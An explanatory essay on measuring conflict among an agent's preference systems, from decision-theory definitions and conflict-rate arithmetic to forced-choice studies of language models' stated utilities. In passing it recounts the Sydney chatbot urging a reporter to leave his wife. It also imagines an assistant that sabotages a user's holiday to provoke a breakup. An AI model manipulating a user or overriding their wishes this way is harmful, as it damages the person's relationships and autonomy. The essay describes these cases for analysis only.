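# Measuring conflict among one agent's preferences from its observed choices

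## What it means for one agent's preferences to conflict

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. An agent here is anything that acts on preferences, such as a person, an animal, a company or an AI system. Decision theory usually assumes that each agent has a single ranking of its options, but people want things that conflict. Someone may care about both being honest and sparing a friend's feelings, and sometimes they cannot do both. An observer who cannot look inside the agent can still watch what it does and try to estimate how often such conflicts occur. This requires a few terms and a definition of conflict precise enough to identify and count each case.

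### Options, outcomes and rankings

An *option* is something the agent can choose to do, and an *outcome* is what results from that choice together with factors the agent does not control. The philosopher Johanna Thoma illustrates the difference with a choice between living on a boat and staying in one's home town. Living on the boat is an option, and one of its possible outcomes is living there with storm damage, which happens only if the boat turns out not to be seaworthy. An observer has to distinguish options from outcomes because a person who chooses the boat and ends up with storm damage has not shown a preference for the damage.

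A *preference* is an agent's own comparison of two things, as when Ann prefers tea to coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives roughly this definition. Liking and disliking can also be described as comparisons. To favour an outcome is to prefer its happening to its not happening, so Ann favours rain if she would rather have rain than no rain.

A *preference ordering* ranks a set of options from best to worst. For example, a traveller might rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam (a holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, 2015). Theorists usually require the ordering to be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either ranks one higher or ranks them equally. They also usually require it to be transitive, meaning that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as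 good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam, so strict preferences cannot form a loop.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns 5 to vanilla ice cream, 8 to chocolate and 0 to no ice cream. Because the sizes of the gaps between these numbers matter as well as their order, the numbers also determine which gambles the agent prefers. The agent would choose a 70% chance of chocolate, worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, over a certain vanilla, but would choose the vanilla over a 50% chance of chocolate, which is worth only 4.

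The gaps in utility are inferred from choices among lotteries. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. A scale running from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4, would represent the same choices, because nothing in them fixes the zero or the unit. Comparing the sizes of different people's utilities therefore requires further assumptions. Assigning separate utility functions to one person's separate concerns can raise a similar difficulty.

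### The loaf and the soldier

A *preference system* is one coherent set of likes and dislikes within an agent, such as its concern for honesty or its concern for money. An agent may have several, and two of them conflict when they favour different options in the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal version, which treats an agent's concerns as a list of preference relations. The list is conflict-free if no relation on it ranks an alternative X strictly above an alternative Y while another ranks Y strictly above X.

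A client's choice between two designs for a new building illustrates the test. If the plain design is cheaper and the elaborate one more beautiful, her concern for cost conflicts with her concern for looks. If she finds them equally beautiful, the two concerns don't conflict, because only cost favors one design over the other, and she can choose the plain one without doing worse on cost or looks.

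Suppose a shopper wants a loaf of bread that is both large and cheap. Large loaves tend to cost more, so the two wishes favour different loaves. The shop sells 400 grams for £1.20 and 800 grams for £2.00. If the shopper values each extra 100 grams at 15 pence, the additional bread is worth 60 pence but costs 80, so the shopper buys the small loaf. At 25 pence per 100 grams, the additional bread is worth £1, so the shopper buys the large one. Both wishes come in degrees, and a rate of exchange between them settles the choice.

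The conflict may shrink further once we know why the shopper wants a large loaf. If the goal is to get the most calories for the money, the shopper can choose by the ratio of calories to price. If it is to go to the shop less often, the shopper can buy several cheap loaves and freeze them.

A person who tries to be both a soldier and a Christian who loves his enemies and turns the other cheek has commitments that look more like rules than quantities. If he is ordered to fire on an enemy position, he cannot trade a little love for a little more obedience at a steady rate, and firing to wound may well break both rules. Reasoning from such rules can go in a circle or support several incompatible answers equally well. His problem may therefore have no best answer, while the shopper's problem is smooth and has one. People who call the shopper's choice of loaf a mere trade-off and reserve the word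 "conflict" for the soldier have this difference in mind.

There is reason to be suspicious of this distinction. A theorist who says that conflict is bad, and then answers the example of the untroubled shopper by saying that only tangled moral cases count, has limited the claim to the cases where it is hardest to check. The theorist does have some grounds for the distinction, since moral commitments often take the form of prohibitions and thresholds, and choices about bread may be a poor guide to them. But the shopper's two wishes still conflict, because they rank the large and small loaves in opposite orders, which is all the formal definition requires.

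Psychologists have generally used the word in this wide sense. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, observed that choosing often produces conflict, and that the notion has no role in the classical theory, where each alternative simply has a value and the chooser takes the highest. The conflict they had in mind arises from having to make trade-offs, and Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, trace the idea back to work by Kurt Lewin in 1933 and Neal Miller in 1944. (Whether such conflict makes people put off deciding is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

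The real difference between the shopper and the soldier may be the rate of exchange. In *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, Bruce Edmonds imagines an agent that wants both income and love, and argues that there might be no meaningful way to convert one into the other. In his chess example, a player early in the game cannot calculate through to a win, so she judges positions by rough indicators such as the number of pieces, control of the central squares and time left on the clock. She trades these off against each other, but at a rate that changes with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the rate results from her decision-making and cannot have driven the decision.

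That suggests counting both the shopper and the soldier as cases of conflict, and treating how hard each case is to settle as a separate question. An observer who wanted to count only the hard cases would first have to judge which ones were hard, and behaviour alone seldom shows this. Because the wide definition includes a great deal of ordinary shopping, a high count does not by itself indicate that anything is wrong with the agent.

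### What conflict is not

An observer can see the same hesitation in an agent who is merely indifferent. An indifferent agent ranks two options equally, like a diner who finds no reason to pick one of two nearby restaurants over the other, and neither choice goes against any of her preferences. An agent in conflict has reasons for each option, and they may be strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda go extinct.

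An agent with a single, settled preference ordering can still choose inconsistently through random error. It may misread a label, press the wrong button, or be unable to tell two options apart, such as cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar. An occasional choice against the agent's usual ranking is therefore weak evidence of a second preference system that favours the other option.

An agent's preferences conflict only if it holds them at the same time, whereas a change of mind replaces one preference with another. Someone who ate meat in May and gave it up in June may have had no conflict in either month. Conflict is harder to distinguish from a change of mind when an agent switches back and forth. Edmonds points out that a person can flip between two courses of action while circumstances change only slowly and in one direction. He attributes this to the agent holding two equally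 good models of its own goals and trying each in turn, finding neither satisfactory for long.

Disagreement between agents has the same formal structure as conflict within one agent, and the comparison of a divided person to a divided state goes back to Plato. Two friends planning a holiday can rank the options in opposite orders even if neither has any internal conflict. Unlike a single agent, they can resolve the disagreement by taking separate holidays. Tests that distinguish conflict from indifference and error take some work to construct, but researchers need to draw these distinctions before counting conflicts.

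### Parts and a rule that combines them

*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay on AI alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want), combines these ideas in a toy model. The essay's ideas are mostly those of the researcher Jan Kulveit. In the model, an agent consists of several parts with different goals or preferences, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. The parts need not be agents themselves. For the shopper, the parts are a wish for size and a wish for thrift, the shared picture includes the price of bread, and the mechanism weighs pence against grams.

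Where the parts do not conflict, the combining rule has an easy job. It can prefer X to Y whenever any part does, and no other part will be worse served. Where they do conflict, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes five common ways to proceed:

- convert every concern into one currency, such as money, and add up;
- treat opposed preferences as cancelling out, so that the options come out level;
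- go with the majority of the concerns;
- weigh them by intuition, case by case;
- revise one of the concerns until it no longer clashes.

Each of these methods has a drawback. Cancelling lets a trivial disadvantage in one respect cancel out a large advantage in another, and intuitive weighing doesn't guard against inconsistency. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also always produce a complete and transitive overall ordering. An agent may therefore lack such an ordering even if each part of the agent has one.

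Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that the parts come first. They think people construct an overall preference when asked for it, influenced by the wording of the question and the setting, and often supply the separate reasons afterwards as rationalisations. Robert Nozick held that a person making a decision assigns weights to her reasons rather than discovering weights that were already there. If that is right, the parts-and-rule picture describes some choices much better than others. It probably suits the client with her building designs, who can list her concerns before she sees any drawings. It suits food preferences less well, because they seem to depend partly on habit.

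### Why an observer needs to know

Anyone trying to give an agent what it wants has to decide what that means. *The self-unalignment problem* offers three possible meanings: what the agent's rule for combining its parts' preferences produces, what the individual parts want, or what a better rule would produce. "Better" here means Pareto-optimal, so no alternative would serve one part more without serving another less.

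The candidates for what a person wants can differ widely. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to make him more productive at work. An assistant that takes the request literally might conclude that he would get more done if he stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, which also take up his attention. An assistant can do just as badly by serving a person's separate preferences while overriding the rule that combines them. Suppose a woman asks for help choosing a holiday with her partner. The assistant reasons that, after enough reflection, she would want to leave him, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Both assistants can claim to have served the person's wishes.

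The same essay applies the point to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The reporter presumably wanted to stay married, and arguably he also wanted the shocking story that he got.

These puzzles mostly do not arise when all the parts favour the same option. In that case the three candidates agree, as long as the agent's actual rule never rejects an option that all the parts favour. A would-be helper can therefore learn how often the choice between the candidates matters by measuring how often the parts disagree.

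How well an observer can predict an agent's choices also depends on how often its preference systems conflict. Many economists leave the causes of choice unexplained, and for some purposes they are surely right. A baker forecasting sales, for example, needs to know little more than which loaf people buy. Edmonds objects that a single utility function read off from choices explains nothing if its only support is those same choices. To be useful, it must predict what the agent will do in other settings, and it can't do that if the agent's trade-offs change with the setting. Suppose the preference systems agree in nine situations out of ten. An observer who knows the systems can predict the agent's choice in those nine without knowing how it weighs one system against another, but needs the weights to predict the tenth. To find out how often a real agent's preference systems conflict, the observer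 can sample outcomes and count the cases in which one system favours what another disfavours.

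## Counting opposed preferences in observed behaviour

In 2010, Phil Goetz, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggested a way to make this count. He had proposed a model in which an agent's values form a network. Each value has a strength between 0 and 1, and each pair of values has a number between -1 and 1 measuring how far the two support the same behaviour. He combined these numbers into a single internal conflict score for the agent.

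A reader asked whether a value in this network recommends one action at each moment or backs several to different degrees, and whether the agent then holds an election among its values. Goetz replied that he had meant only to model some features of what people ordinarily call values, not to describe how an agent thinks. He then explained in a few sentences how an observer could find the disagreements from outside, leaving some decisions to whoever wants to use the method.

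### The procedure

The observer works through five steps:

1. List the agent's preference systems, describing each by the outcomes it prefers and the outcomes it does not.
2. Watch the agent act over a period of time.
3. Put the outcome of each action into a class.
4. Find the preference systems that have a view on that outcome.
5. Count every pair of those systems whose views are opposite.

Suppose Ruth tells a friend that the play he has written is dull. The observer has listed three preference systems for her: honesty, kindness and thrift. Honesty favours the outcome, kindness disfavours it, and thrift is neutral because no money is involved. Of the three possible pairs, only honesty and kindness are opposed, so the observer adds one opposed pair to the tally and waits for Ruth's next action.

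Goetz remarked that the observer doesn't have to record the outcomes. The observer watches to get a realistic mix of them, in which common outcomes appear more often than rare ones. Listing every possible outcome and checking each once would give rare outcomes as much weight as common ones.

Goetz mentioned another method, for an observer who knows how the agent works internally. If the agent has a limited number of possible actions, the observer can vary the strength of each value and see which actions become more or less likely. This would be a more direct test, but few observers can adjust a person's values. He thought it would also be narrower, since it would detect only the part of a preference system that someone can write down as a proposition.

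### From a count to a rate

The number of opposed pairs grows the longer an agent is observed, so the count alone can't be used to compare one agent with another. It needs a denominator, which Goetz did not give. A natural choice is the number of *judged pairs*, meaning pairs in which both systems have a preference. The *conflict rate* is then the number of opposed pairs divided by the number of judged pairs, over a stated sample of outcomes.

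The calculation assigns each preference system a mark for each outcome class: +1 if the system favours the outcome, -1 if it disfavours it and 0 if it does neither. For each class, the product of two systems' marks is -1 if the pair is opposed, +1 if the two agree and 0 if at least one of the marks is 0. A pair with a product of 0 is not a judged pair.

When the list is long, the observer can use a shortcut. If *p* systems favour an outcome class and *q* disfavour it, each occurrence has *p* × *q* opposed pairs and (*p* + *q*)(*p* + *q* - 1)/2 judged pairs. The observer multiplies both figures by the number of times the class occurred, sums each over all the classes, and divides the total of opposed pairs by the total of judged pairs.

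Suppose the observer watches Ruth perform 100 actions, which fall into four classes.

| Class | Example | Times | Honesty | Kindness | Thrift | Judged pairs | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A sincere compliment | 50 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 50 × 1 = 50 | 50 × 0 = 0 |
| b | An unwelcome truth | 20 | +1 | -1 | 0 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| c | A present for a friend | 20 | 0 | +1 | -1 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
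| d | A polite lie to get out of a costly outing | 10 | -1 | +1 | +1 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Total | | 100 | | | | 120 | 60 |

Ruth's conflict rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. Class d has more weight in this rate than its share of the actions because all three systems count for or against it. Honesty opposes both kindness and thrift, which agree, so each polite lie adds three judged pairs, two of them opposed.

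Giving the four classes equal weight produces a different answer. Each class then counts once, for a total of six judged pairs and four opposed pairs, or 67%. The figure rises because sincere compliments, which involve no conflict, make up half of what Ruth does but only a quarter of the classes. The equal-weight figure also depends on how finely the observer divides the classes. Splitting compliments into compliments on cooking and compliments on clothes would lower it to 4 out of 7, or 57%, while the rate based on Ruth's actual behaviour would stay at 50%. (That rate has sampling error of its own, since another hundred actions would come in a slightly different mix.)

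Dividing only by judged pairs, which exclude any pair in which a system has no preference, also keeps irrelevant systems from changing the rate. If the observer instead divided by all three pairs for every action, the denominator would be 300 and the rate 20%. Adding a fourth system with no preference about any of these outcomes, such as a concern for good chess, would then raise the denominator to 600 and halve the rate to 10%, although nothing about Ruth's life had changed.

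The maximum possible conflict rate falls towards one half as more systems favour or oppose the same outcome. With three systems, at least two must be on the same side, so at most two of the three pairs can be opposed. With ten, the most evenly divided outcome has 25 opposed pairs out of 45, or 56%, and with twenty it has 100 out of 190, or 53%. A rate of 50% is therefore moderate if only two systems ever favour or oppose an outcome at once, and close to the maximum if twenty do.

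An observer could avoid the ceiling by reporting the share of actions with at least one opposed pair. For Ruth this is 50 actions out of 100, which happens to match her conflict rate. But this share can't fall as the observer adds systems to the list, because a new system can create a conflict but never remove one. With either measure, comparing two agents is safest when their lists are about the same length.

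### What watching the agent contributes

Only the column of times in Ruth's table comes from watching her. The observer supplied the three preference systems and their marks before she did anything.

The frequencies affect the conflict rate. If Ruth told 50 polite lies and paid 10 sincere compliments, with everything else unchanged, 140 of 200 pairs would be opposed, and her rate would be 70%. The marks matter just as much. Suppose Ines does the same hundred things as Ruth, and differs from her only in thinking it kind to tell people what they would rather not hear. Her kindness favours the unwelcome truths in class b, so those 20 opposed pairs disappear and her rate is 40 out of 120, or 33%, even though her observable behaviour is identical to Ruth's.

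So it is only partly true that this method measures conflict from behaviour alone. The observer can see from behaviour how often each outcome occurs, but has to get the marks another way, such as by asking the agent, relying on general knowledge of what honesty or kindness requires, or working them out from a separate set of choices.

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each of 31,000 short, human-written descriptions of situations. The model also labelled each item as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on the context. This method uses general knowledge, so it doesn't require observing anyone's behaviour. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant.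 These labels correspond to marks of -1, +1 and 0, so the lie has one opposed pair out of one judged pair.

The researchers asked people to check a tenth of the collection. All three annotators agreed that 91% of the listed items were good and that 87% of the labels for support or opposition were correct. Agreement was high, but a few wrong marks can change a conflict rate greatly. Sorensen and colleagues trained a smaller model on the collection, and one of its published outputs concerns driving at the maximum speed of the road. Efficiency supports the action and six items oppose it, giving 6 opposed pairs out of 21, or 29%. The six include rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws. But if "maximum speed" means the speed limit, driving at it is legal. Changing those three marks to support gives 12 opposed pairs, or 57%.

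The same output marks the right to freedom of movement as "either", which has no counterpart among the three marks. This usually means that the description is too vague. In another example from Sorensen and colleagues, the value of consent might support or oppose "Leticia kisses Marco", but it opposes the kiss once the description adds that Marco doesn't agree. An observer who finds that a system might favour or oppose a class of outcomes can often resolve the ambiguity by dividing the class.

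There is some evidence that marks obtained this way reflect real difficulty. The researchers had their model combine its marks into an overall judgement of an action, weighting each value by its relevance. The model's judgements were less certain for moral scenarios that an earlier dataset had classed as highly ambiguous than for those it had classed as clear. This supports using the marks as a rough guide to which situations are contested. It gives less support to using them to measure one agent's conflict, because Ruth may find a question easy that divides the public, or agonise over one that most people find obvious.

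Asking Ruth directly would be better in that respect, but Goetz had given a reason to doubt that such a list has a correct version. His earlier essay *Ethics is not geometry* argues that the only preferences anyone can determine unambiguously are the ones people act on, which may differ from the ones they believe they have. Suppose an observer interviews Fred about his preferences, writes them down, and then finds that Fred consistently deviates from them in the same direction. According to the essay, there is no principled way to decide whether Fred is biased or has a preference he didn't mention.

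It illustrates the problem with a story, possibly true, about a psychology professor who paced while lecturing. His students agreed to look interested when he moved to the left and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the term he was lecturing from the front left corner, and he hadn't noticed until they asked him why. He may have come to prefer the left or just preferred an attentive audience.

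An observer using the five steps would have to choose which preferences to list. If the list includes both a liking for attention and a liking for the left corner, the two agree at every lecture that term. They would conflict the following term if the man kept to his corner while the new students were livelier on the right. If the list includes only the liking for attention, the observer would find no conflict in the same lectures and would treat his keeping to the corner as an unhelpful habit.

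The count still has value. According to the essay, a claim about a particular person's values can be true or false as long as it is confined to that person's surroundings and way of making decisions. Sampling Ruth's own actions respects that limit, though borrowing marks from a general collection stretches it. The conflict rate is best read as how often Ruth's preference systems clash in the life she leads, assuming that the list correctly identifies those systems and the marks correctly show what each one favours.

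### Comparing the outcome with the options forgone

Even an observer with a perfect list can miscount. Suppose the dull play in Ruth's example opens on Friday in front of several critics, and her friend asks on Monday what she thinks of it. She can only tell him or keep quiet, and if she keeps quiet, he will hear the same verdict in public and realise that she knew. Her preference for honesty favours telling him now. Her preference for kindness counts against hurting him, but it also favours a private word on Monday over public humiliation on Friday. Both preferences therefore recommend telling him, but the table still records an opposed pair because it scores an unwelcome truth as +1 for honesty and -1 for kindness.

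The mark for kindness is a mistake because it is based on comparing the unwelcome truth with an ordinary week in which the friend hears nothing unpleasant, and Ruth had no way of giving him that week. Preferences are comparisons, whereas concepts such as "good" and "desired", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, evaluate a single thing. An observer who marks an outcome on its own treats a preference like one of these concepts, and then has to supply the other half of the comparison.

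Kindness favours telling the unwelcome truth here, because if Ruth doesn't tell her friend, the critics will. But an observer who assigns the same mark to all unwelcome truths can't take this into account, since what would have happened if the truth had been withheld varies from one occasion to the next.

The same shortcut can also hide a conflict. Suppose Ruth has more time and tells her friend, truthfully, that she loved the set. Honesty and kindness both get +1, so the table records agreement. But if the option she passed up was to give her full opinion of the play, her preference for honesty favoured that option and her preference for kindness favoured the compliment. The table misses this conflict, which she settled by finding something nice to say that was also true.

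Both kinds of error can occur in one sample and partly cancel out. Suppose that for 15 of Ruth's 20 unwelcome truths, the only alternative was both less honest and less kind, and that 10 of her 50 compliments replaced a franker opinion. Correcting these errors removes 15 opposed pairs and adds 10, leaving 55 out of 120. The conflict rate falls only from 50% to 46%, although 25 of the 100 actions had been misclassified. A rate that barely changes under correction may still be a poor guide to which of Ruth's actions involved a conflict.

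The remedy is to score comparisons. For an action with one alternative, a preference system gets +1 if it ranks the action above the alternative, -1 if below, and 0 if it ranks them equally. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how people and AI models judge chatbot responses. A person or model chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt, using a list of principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm". Each principle gets +1 or -1 depending on which response it favours, or 0 if it favours neither. Two principles conflict if one gets +1 and the other gets -1. In one example, the responses are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". A principle of being helpful favours the first, and a principle of referring people to experts favours the second.

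Buyl and colleagues sort every pair of responses into consensus (at least one principle has a preference and no two disagree), conflict (at least two disagree) or indifference (none has a preference). One disagreement among the principles counts the same as ten, so the share of response pairs in conflict is more like the share of Ruth's actions with at least one opposed pair than like her conflict rate. The marks again come from outside the choice being studied. The definitions assume a perfect judge of each principle, but the experiments use a language model instead. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that many principles are too vague to apply without some judgement.

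When two options are compared in this way, the agent's choice does not affect whether there is a conflict. If Ruth had given her full opinion instead of praising the set, honesty's mark would change from -1 to +1 and kindness's from +1 to -1, so their product would still be -1. Her choice shows which system prevailed, but an observer who knows both options can count the opposed pair before she speaks. Watching her still shows how often she faces each pair of options.

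With three or more options, the observer has to decide which comparisons to include. Suppose Ruth praised the set when she could have given her full opinion or insulted her friend with a lie. Honesty and kindness favour different options when praise is compared with the full opinion, but both favour praise over the insult, so the rate of opposition is 50%. If the observer adds two more insulting lies, the rate drops to 25%, because praising the set is both more honest and kinder than any of the lies. An observer can therefore make an agent's preferences look less opposed by adding options that are worse by both standards.

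A more robust rule counts an opposed pair when the two systems rank different options highest. Honesty ranks the full opinion highest and kindness ranks the compliment highest, however many insults are on the list. This rule also fits the definition of conflict as two systems favouring different options in the same situation. It ignores how nearly the agent can satisfy both systems, so it would count a conflict even if tactful criticism would serve each almost as well as its top option. That is acceptable if, as with the shopper and the soldier, whether a conflict exists is separate from how hard it is to settle.

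Finding out what the options were is harder. An observer can see that Ruth praised the set, but not whether she considered giving her full opinion, and it is debatable whether an option she never considered should count as one she passed up. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the options themselves and offering the agent two at a time. They then know exactly what the agent gave up, but because they chose the mix of situations, they can't tell from the results how often the agent's preference systems conflict in ordinary life.

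## Drawing up the list of preference systems

Ruth's list of preference systems included honesty, kindness and thrift before she did anything. An observer studying a real agent needs a source for such names, and must then find out which outcomes each system favours.

The names of the preference systems usually come from outside the agent. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), a study of moral preferences in language models, takes them from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few kinds, such as care and fairness. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses fifteen economic choice tests, the utility formula fixes the list in advance. The formula covers social and environmental preferences but not honesty, so the method cannot detect a preference for honesty. ConflictScope, a program that generates scenarios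 where two values conflict, lets its user choose the list.

To find out what an agent favours, researchers often ask it to compare outcomes two at a time.

### Forced choice

A *forced choice* is a question that makes the agent pick one of two options, with no way to abstain. An observer can turn the answers into a scale in four steps:

1. Describe a set of outcomes and present them to the agent in pairs.
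2. Present each pair again with the options in the opposite order.
3. Repeat both versions several times.
4. Find the numbers for the outcomes that best fit how often the agent chose each one.

Swapping the order of the outcomes keeps a tendency to pick whatever comes first from looking like a preference. An agent that always picks the first outcome will choose each one half the time. Repeating the question shows how firm a preference is, because an agent that chooses an outcome 11 times out of 20 prefers it less firmly than one that chooses it every time. Repetition suits language models better than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in a fresh conversation, while a person remembers her last answer.

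The last step needs a rule that connects the numbers to the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Elo ratings for chess players, uses this one:

P(agent chooses *x* over *y*) = *e*^*u*(*x*) / (*e*^*u*(*x*) + *e*^*u*(*y*))

Here *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) are the numbers for the two outcomes, and *e* is about 2.718. If the numbers are equal, the probability is one half. It approaches certainty as the gap between them grows.

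Suppose an agent chooses a day at the sea over a concert 15 times out of 20. Those odds of 3 to 1 put the sea 1.1 above the concert on a preference scale, since *e*^1.1 is about 3. If the agent also chooses the concert over a museum 15 times out of 20, the concert is 1.1 above the museum. The sea should then be 2.2 above the museum, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or 18 choices out of 20. If the agent chose the sea over the museum only 11 times, no single scale would fit all three results well. Researchers test the fit by fitting the scale to some of the answers and checking how many of the others it predicts.

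*N* outcomes form *N*(*N* - 1)/2 pairs, so the number of questions grows quickly with the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers every pair among 144 scenarios, ten times each, which took 102,960 questions. An observer who only wants the order can use a sorting method, which needs roughly *N* × log₂ *N* comparisons, or about 1,000 for 144 scenarios. But one wrong answer can leave an outcome far from its proper place, and sorting doesn't measure how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another.

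For 500 items, comparing every pair would take 124,750 comparisons, and sorting would take about 4,500. Most large studies would want a number in between. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses 12,500 comparisons over five rounds. Each round gives every item five partners, and earlier answers guide the later pairings.

### A single scale for each language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied forced choice to 23 language models, 18 open-source and five proprietary. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. In each question, they described two outcomes and told the model to say which state of the world it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they put each version of a question to the model ten times. They concentrated on pairs that were close together on the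 scale estimated so far and on outcomes they had seldom compared.

The scale was fitted with a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is the chance that a random draw from *x*'s curve is higher than one from *y*'s. An outcome that is chosen inconsistently gets a wide curve.

Larger models had more coherent preferences by several measures. Their answers split near 50-50 on fewer pairs. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and checked whether a model's preferences among them formed a loop. Coin flips would produce a loop in a quarter of such sets, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. The fitted scales predicted more of the held-out choices for larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named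 the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the exchange rates implied by the scales were also disturbing. On the scale for OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan appeared to be worth about ten in the United States.

Later work has confirmed that the answers are coherent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same link between capability and coherence with new sets of outcomes and more models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scales for seven newer models in four subject areas. The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area.

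Researchers disagree more about what the answers mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o compared the value of lives in different countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently valued the lives equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The ranking may therefore be partly due to the lack of a neutral answer.

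Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this. They found that models sometimes answer "A" whatever the order of the options, and they took this as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50-50 split, and this improved the fit of the scales. But averaging can't remove a slight lean towards one country that appears only because the model has to pick.

The setting of the question also affects the measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the scales changed little with translation, typing errors, different wording or a preceding stretch of unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead had models make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, in one experiment about countries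 and another about 50 general outcomes. The general outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about four for one or 25 for one, depending on its direction.

Zhou and Ackerman found a further gap, between what models choose and what they work for. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Plain instructions to try hard raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. *AI Revealed Preferences* points out that Mazeika and colleagues tested stated preferences,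 and cites concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in preferences inferred from what models do.

The method's main limitation for counting conflicts is that it produces one utility function per model, not a list of separate preference systems. This would be a problem even if every answer were sincere. Suppose honesty adds 3 to the value of telling an unwelcome truth and kindness subtracts 3. The total is 0, the same as for an outcome that no system cares about, so an observer can't tell conflict from indifference by looking at the total.

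High coherence doesn't rule out conflict either. The shopper's wishes for a large loaf and a low price favour different loaves, but the choices stay consistent because the shopper trades size against price at a steady rate.

An observer could adapt forced choice by asking about one standard at a time, such as which option is more honest or which is kinder, and building a separate scale for each. Buyl and colleagues did something similar when they used a language model to judge responses against each principle separately. With ten systems and 12,500 comparisons per scale, this takes 125,000 comparisons. The wording also matters, because *From Stability to Inconsistency* reports that asking in several phrasings exposes inconsistencies that a single phrasing misses. These answers may not reveal the agent's preferences, since it can know which option is more honest without caring about honesty.

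### Choices and the reasons people give

People's explanations of their choices may also name the systems involved. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses a spring 2020 survey on energy policy from Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market. They could then explain each choice in writing, and 876 did so at least once.

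Four annotators read the 3,229 explanations and agreed on a list of 18 values. For their experiments, Liscio and colleagues kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. They linked a value to a policy if at least 20 explanations of that policy, across all participants, mentioned it, so every participant started with the same table of links.

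The researchers compared five ways of ranking the values for each participant:

- Points alone: a value's score is the sum of the points that the participant gave to the policies linked to it.
- Explanations alone: a value's score is the number of times the participant mentioned it.
- Points with tie-breaks: if two values tie, the one that the participant mentioned goes first.
- Explanations over choices: if the points rank an unmentioned value above one that the participant gave as a reason for a policy, the unmentioned value loses its link to that policy.
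- Explanations against each other: if a participant explains one policy by leadership and another by self-determination, each value loses its link to the policy that the other one explained.

A sixth ranking combined the last three methods on this list.

Suppose a participant gives the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. By points alone, cost-effectiveness scores 100, cooperation 80, nature 70, leadership 60 and self-determination 30. The participant explains the 30 points for the market only by saying somebody has to take charge, which the annotators would label leadership. The rule that gives explanations priority over choices then removes the market's links to cost-effectiveness and cooperation. Their scores fall to 70 and 50, and cooperation drops from second place to fourth because the participant didn't mention it.

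Two evaluators who knew the survey judged which of two values mattered more to a given participant. Where they agreed, the combined ranking matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the ranking from points alone. The ranking from explanations alone did nearly as well as the combined one, but the method that only set explanations against each other did slightly worse than points alone.

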